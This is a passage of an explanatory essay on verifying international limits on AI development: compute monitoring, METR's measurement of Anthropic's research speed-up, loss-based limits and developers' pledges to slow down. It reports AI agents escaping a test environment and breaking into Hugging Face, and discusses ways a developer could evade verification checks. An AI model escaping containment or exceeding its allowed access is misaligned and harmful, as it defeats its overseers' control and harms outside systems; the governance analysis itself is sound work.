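Honest developers can also fail verification, because computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. For inference, there are fairly simple fixes, such as whole-number arithmetic. For training, the verifier may have to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate.

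If the violation happens on undeclared chips, every segment in the log can be accurate, and the verifier will not detect the violation however many segments it re-runs. Sampling can establish that the log is accurate, but the verifier needs some other way to establish that it covers all the chips.

### Recording network traffic

A verifier could also use *network taps*, devices that copy a random sample of the traffic between servers, or even between individual chips. The verifier would then check whether the sample fits the declared work.

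Taps on data links become more useful, and harder to build, the closer they are to the chip. Links at the chip are proprietary and carry terabytes a second, so chip companies would probably have to redesign some hardware. Links between servers are slower and more standard, but a tap on one carrying 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer also has to share the key. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

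Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. Their device would compute a *hash* of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data was. The process would go as follows:

1. The verifier receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
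2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
3. The developer has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.
4. Computers there check the data against the declared work.

Passive optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites parts of their headers, because a cheater could hide information in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

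The device would make it hard for the developer to get the results of a secret training run out of the building without leaving a record, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. Someone would also have to make sure that data had no other way out of the building. The design doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

### Power, bandwidth and inspections

A data centre's operator could let the verifier attach power meters and other sensors to the machines. The verifier might then estimate the total computing the chips did and compare it with the declared work. This estimate is difficult because chips' efficiency varies from below 1 percent of their theoretical peak to around 90 percent.

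Even a small uncertainty about how efficiently a developer uses its chips matters. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s takes 2.9 million chip-days at 40 percent of peak performance, but 2.3 million at 50 percent. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest developer reaches only 40, a fifth of the developer's chip time would appear unexplained. If the verifier instead assumes 40 percent, a developer that secretly reaches 50 would have almost 600,000 chip-days available for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency and offer technical help to developers that fall short of it.

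Sensors might also distinguish training from inference by their patterns of power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a determined state, which could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20 percent slower. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once, while recording the power pattern of the approved work. The inspector would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. They think this could be ready within two years, but it's unclear how stable the patterns would be. Researchers are still working on this in papers such as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

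Restricting the connections between chips may be more promising than measuring what the chips do. The operator would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod could still answer customers' questions in text, but it couldn't exchange data with other pods fast enough to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables and installing cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could set up the pods in under a year with existing equipment. The limits might hinder permitted work with images or video, and they could fail if developers learn to train models over slow connections.

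Inspectors could also count chips today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras would help monitor sites between visits. Inspectors need the cooperation of whoever runs the data centre, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is usually another company.

### Asking the staff

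Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so they could start sooner than most technical checks. The difficulty is letting people talk safely. A state that wanted to cheat might watch its engineers and their computers, so a telephone hotline wouldn't be enough.

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. An employee could read the developer's declarations on a supervised computer and point out anything that didn't match their own work. Rewards might also encourage employees to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

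These methods work best when many people know about a violation. A developer could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team and tell everyone else as little as possible. This will get easier as AI does more of the research, although somebody still has to run the data centre and give the orders.

### The disclosure problem

A check that reveals enough to convince a rival may also reveal trade or military secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could reveal how fast the monitored country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of plain compliance reports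 might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley argues that fear of spying reinforces itself. It makes a country restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which make the fear of spying worse. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might be spies. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

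Most of the proposed remedies have a computer check the secrets and report to the verifier only whether the developer complied. *Confidential computing*, a feature of some recent chips, runs an agreed program on data that the parties keep hidden from each other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works on a limited scale for data that isn't very sensitive, but that it will take a few more years of intense effort to make it work for the most sensitive computations. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

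Another remedy is a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it knows they perform the tests properly. The developer controls the room around them, supervises the operators and limits what information leaves, perhaps to a single yes or no for each test.

Limiting answers to yes or no would protect the weights very well. Each answer gives away one bit of information, while a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. At a thousand answers a day, extracting the model would take around three million years. But a few well-chosen questions could reveal shorter secrets, such as whether a developer uses a particular training method or whether a site does military work. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers, and a developer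 that knows the questions in advance may find it easier to cheat.

Fixed tests also can't follow up on something odd the way a human inspector could. Inspectors could live on site with little contact with home, or AI systems could do the inspecting and have their memories wiped afterwards. The second option requires an AI that both countries trust, which would be difficult when they don't trust each other's chips.

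Daley wants any monitoring system to be "filterable", meaning the inspected party can confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley still considers it conjecture that anyone can do this for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

The problem is less severe inside one country, where a regulator could read a developer's code under a duty of confidentiality, without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can make up for less mature tools. The technical remedies matter most between rivals such as the United States and China, where neither side wants to grant that access.

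### What a verifier can do without the developer

A verifier can use satellites, power data and spies without any company's consent, so how well these methods work shows whether verification can do without developers. They work well at the largest scale. OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and that much demand is hard to hide.

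A data centre with 5,000 H100s could pass for an ordinary industrial site, since it draws perhaps 7 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. A developer that wanted to break an agreement would have good reason to spread the work over small sites like this. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres may be effective above about 50,000 chips, but they prefer to track chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, partly because a state could build underground or underwater.

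Intelligence agencies could recruit an engineer or break into a developer's network to obtain records that the developer refused to share, so none of the checks strictly requires the developer's consent. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing its source, and finding no evidence doesn't prove that none exists. Developers are also trying to make their networks harder to break into, for good reasons of their own.

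The checks differ in whose help they need:

| Check | Help from the developer | Help from the data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Register of declared work | Yes | Yes, to confirm the chip-hours |
| Re-running samples | Yes, including weights, code and data | Little, if the verifier has a trusted cluster |
| Recording network traffic | Yes, to produce and explain the data | Yes |
| Power measurements | Yes, to declare the work or set a baseline | Yes |
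| Slow links between pods | Only to accept the limits | Yes |
| Counting chips | No | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Yes for regular visits; a whistleblower can act alone | The same, for its own staff |
| Satellites and intelligence | No | No |

How much a verifier needs the developer depends on the rule being verified. If countries agreed to limit how many AI chips anyone may own, the verifier would have to find and count the chips but wouldn't need to know what they were used for. If countries agreed to shut some data centres down completely, power readings and perhaps thermal images could confirm that they were off.

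Those are blunt rules, and the second would also stop much useful work. But if a rule lets developers keep working and forbids only certain kinds of training or automated research, the verifier has to know what the computations were for. That requires the developer's records, which a government can demand by law even if the developer is unwilling.

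## How AI companies measure their own speed-up, and what outsiders may see

A rule on automated AI research needs a measure of how much AI speeds up that research. Suppose two countries agree that no developer may let AI more than double the pace at which its models improve. Someone has to work out the old pace and the new one, and the data for both (scores of unreleased models, training records, staff numbers) belong to the developer.

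Outsiders can learn about a company's speed-up data in three ways. The company can publish its own figures (*self-report*). It can invite outsiders in and decide what to show them. Or inspectors can have a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, as they do at a nuclear plant under safeguards. So far, the public evidence on the speed-up has come from self-report and invitation.

### What the companies report about themselves

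The easiest things to count aren't very informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI counted the work its agents do, and by September its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A day an agent spends on a useless experiment adds as much to that figure as a day spent finding a better training method.

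Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate research output from code output. Kwa calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI speeds them up, but people may answer a different question from the one intended. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the *value* of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic had earlier published a fourfold productivity figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every employee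 do four hours' work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings, and describes that as very unlikely.

OpenAI has published the widest range of figures. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. In November OpenAI published figures on agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and model capabilities. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents could complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on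 inference, and OpenAI said humans were still central to the work.

The September milestone and the November success rate can both be accurate, since a system may complete some multi-day tasks and fail half of the shorter ones. But OpenAI defined the milestone, chose the tests and announced that it had passed, and a verifier would want different parties to do those three jobs.

Figures like these are also hard to compare across companies, because each company uses its own tasks and index. Each also has reasons to overstate its speed-up, which may impress investors, or to understate it, which might keep regulators away.

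### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

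METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes training metrics, the compute used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked from records and interviews.

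One of the more useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones, which outsiders cannot do from launch dates alone.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

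| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval in the main analysis allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

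The overall judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

Those ranges would make a rule with a threshold of twice the old rate hard to enforce. A developer whose true rate was 2.2 times the old one could pick a reasonable analysis that gave 1.4 and claim to comply. The parties would have to agree on the index, the models to include and the starting date before anyone knew which choices would suit them.

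They would also have to agree on how to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors 0.2 times. That would reach the limit set by a rule against any doubling, but not the limit set by a rule that counted only AI's contribution.

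METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

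Anthropic already has a rule of this kind. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

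Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working for the models to improve twice as fast. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and when two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Suppose compute grows at rate *c* and efficiency at rate *s*. To double the total, *c* + *s*, without buying compute any faster, a developer needs efficiency to grow at 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, which is

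2 + *c*/*s*

times its old rate. If compute had been growing between half as fast as efficiency and equally fast, this gives 2.5 to 3, which is Cotra's estimate. Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share in it, are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that they would have to work roughly 10 times as fast.

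This is close to the average speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take less than a fourfold speed-up of the researchers if that weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and more than a twentyfold speed-up if it were 0.3.

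Even so, the calculation shows how "twice as fast" and "ten times as fast" could both describe the same company in the same month. If an agreement limited "the speed-up from AI" without saying whose speed, each side could pick the figure that suited it.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In its private report, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

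METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they were already past the company's early warning threshold. Although the public report was arguably accurate, nobody could have reached that finding from it alone.

### What Anthropic redacted

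Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

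Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was that the details were confidential and might help rival developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work. The reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commerce, since publishing methods for faster research would speed up everybody. But it also applies to nearly everything worth knowing on this subject, because evidence is more useful to a rival the better it explains why research is going faster.

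AI companies' work can be verified without making the details public, just as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants without publishing their details. Verification depends on whether the parties to an agreement trust someone who has seen the details, and whether that person could insist on seeing them.

### The dispute over what to measure

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that all developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended tracking how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the *loss* is

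*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale, e^*L* with natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results on a fixed set of data from the company's codebase, accepting that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss in these results fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

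Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. One advantage over a cap on compute is that loss also reflects gains in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who preferred loss to compute for that reason.

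Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve and some objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

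A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit rose. These are serious objections to using loss as the *only* limit. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give loss.

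The companies disagree about when to slow down as well as what to measure, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that a limit can apply to a level or to a rate. OpenAI's proposed limits are levels, so a developer would stop at the same point however slowly it got there. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a rate, so a developer could stay within it while its models became arbitrarily capable, as long as they improved gradually. A rate also needs a baseline, which is one of the things METR found uncertain.

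Loss is a practical measure for a verifier because a computer can calculate it from a model's weights and a piece of text, with no interviews and no guess about what would have happened without AI. In the kind of jointly guarded data centre that Baker and colleagues describe, the computer could output only whether the loss was above the agreed limit.

The text would have to be new to every developer, since a model that had trained on it would score too well. The parties would also need a common unit, because companies divide text into tokens differently. A developer near the limit might submit a deliberately weakened model or hide a better one, so the verifier would still need the developer's training records. But the score would be much easier to argue about than an estimate of how much faster the developer's research has become.

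### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's eleven weeks of work showed what one company was like at one time. An *embedded* evaluator would stay at the company, with access similar to an employee's, and could notice changes as they happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed the idea in a September essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported it.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

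Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, an evaluator can see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says this requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, so they can't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks a little like the one at the Hercules plant in Utah, where Soviet inspectors spent years at the edge of a private site. Hercules could not expel the inspectors if it disliked their reports, but Anthropic controls what METR may publish and, because it invited METR, presumably how long METR stays.

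An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to be gentle, because if it is too critical it may lose that access and the work its reputation depends on. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, which reduces this pressure, but it uses models and access that it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided. A company can also choose not to invite any evaluator.

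The record so far is better than one would expect from this objection. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. In August, Anthropic let METR in again, with more access, and METR then reported that the company's public account that month had understated the acceleration. Invited access thus produced findings that no law required, including some unfavorable to the company.

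This case supports only limited conclusions. The main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, came out two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and it was not obviously bad news for buyers. A finding that stopped the company from launching a product would be a harder test. Anthropic also wanted METR there and supplied the records and interviews, both of which a developer intent on cheating could prepare.

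Invited access seems good enough to inform the public and to catch optimistic or careless self-reports, but an agreement between rivals sets a higher standard. A Chinese developer deciding whether to slow down would have to trust a Californian nonprofit's account of evidence that a Californian company had chosen to show the nonprofit. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted findings, which would at least let one government see them without the company's invitation.

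## What AI developers have said about keeping the option to slow down

METR could study Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Developers would need a reason to accept inspectors they can't turn away. Since June 2026, many of the people who run these companies have given one by saying they want to be able to slow down. They don't all mean the same thing by slowing down, and some of the differences matter a great deal to a verifier.

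The *option to slow down* is the practical ability to slow or halt frontier development later. A developer can want this option and still think that slowing down today would be a mistake. Four other things are easy to confuse with it:

- A *pause now* is a decision to stop at once.
- In a *one-sided pause*, a company stops without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
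- A *conditional promise* is a company's statement that it will slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same.
- A *legal duty* to slow down comes from a government and applies whether or not the company agrees.

The developers are asking for a way to slow down together with their rivals and know that those rivals have slowed down too. Any company can already stop its own work, but this collective option does not exist yet, and much of what it still needs is verification.

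### Promises before June 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, and the leading project would have no duty to slow down.

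In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers. Nobody had a way to verify it, and no leading developer stopped.

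Anthropic's chief executive now wants to slow down but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available at the time. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, unilaterally committed the company to pause training if it could not meet the safety standards for more capable models. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

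OpenAI has made a similar pledge to pause development of any system that reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that level. As of late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A company that makes a one-sided pledge usually also decides when it applies.

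### Anthropic's conditional promise

On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from an option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which would give society and alignment research time to catch up with the technology. Axios describes this as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated way to pause.

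Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions were met. Someone would first have to build systems that let developers check that others around the world have slowed or stopped, and that nobody is using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Other developers at or near the frontier would then have to slow down verifiably.

"We expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, which is weaker than a commitment. It is also unclear which developers count as near the frontier. If a developer six months behind refused to join, Anthropic could say that the condition had not been met, or it could decide that the developer was too far behind to count.

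According to Anthropic, a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, all of which Anthropic left open.

It is hard to settle what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should adjudicate. The trigger could be a measurement, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. But METR's estimate of that figure for Anthropic had a wide range, so two honest developers could disagree about whether the trigger had been met. A pause could end on a fixed date, which is simple to verify but might come before the safety work is finished. It could instead end when researchers reach some goal, such as a reliable way to monitor what models are doing, but the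 developers would have to agree on what counts as reliable. The adjudicator can't be one of the developers, and if the developers are in rival countries, neither government will want the other's regulator to adjudicate.

Anthropic said that even detecting a breach would be hard, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued while others paused could also take the lead. The company cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but added that such verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

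Anthropic also considered pausing alone. It wrote that it could do so immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, because another company would become the front-runner and the wider deliberation would still not happen. Instead, it said its research institute would help build the systems a credible slowdown needs, and that it would bring policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss them.

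### One request from 1,171 employees

Within eight weeks, people at rival companies had asked for much the same thing. The only request in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The published list of signatories had 1,171 names at one point, and Nolan put the number at more than 1,200 the next day.

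The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI lab and Thinking Machines. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In the statement, the signatories did not promise to do anything or ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with the support of a third party.

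The signatures also came from employees and do not bind their employers. Altman gave the statement some support on OpenAI's behalf, telling reporters that the company had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

Some signatories added comments, and their views differ widely beyond the request itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

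Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disputes about the need to pace mostly reflect different expectations of how fast AI will otherwise progress, and this probably explains much of the disagreement here. Someone who expects steady progress can still sign the statement, because the option to slow down is a kind of insurance. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people want the tools to exist, but poor evidence of how many would want to use them in any particular month.

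### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed to start slowing down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He did not mean that companies should halt training.

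His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

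Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. It promised to admit evaluators as observers, not to slow down, but Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise about the pace of development. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei wrote that in the second step, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the lead were six months and China kept its pace, about thirteen two-week delays by American developers would use it up. Amodei wanted to protect that lead, and also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

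For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Amodei argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left both sides with a deterrent.

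The easiest agreement to sign may be harder to verify than some others. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be at least as hard to check. A limit on the speed of AI development would be easier to check in one respect, because it would apply to a few large developers whose records an inspector could examine.

Three of Amodei's main competitors replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times and wording.

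| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he wrote | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12:30 pm | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| 7 pm | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing specific; the details "need working through" |

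Altman's reply was the most useful to a verifier, because someone can check whether the evaluators arrive. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. None of the three said how much slower he was willing to go, and Berkowitz doubted whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. OpenAI came closer to an answer in November, when Jakub Pachocki proposed the common limits on pretraining loss.

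### From a waiting period to a global pause

On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same day, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Both slowdowns are unilateral and don't depend on what anyone else does.

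The same announcement included a 14-day wait before a new model can be used to help improve the next one. Anthropic may lengthen this wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

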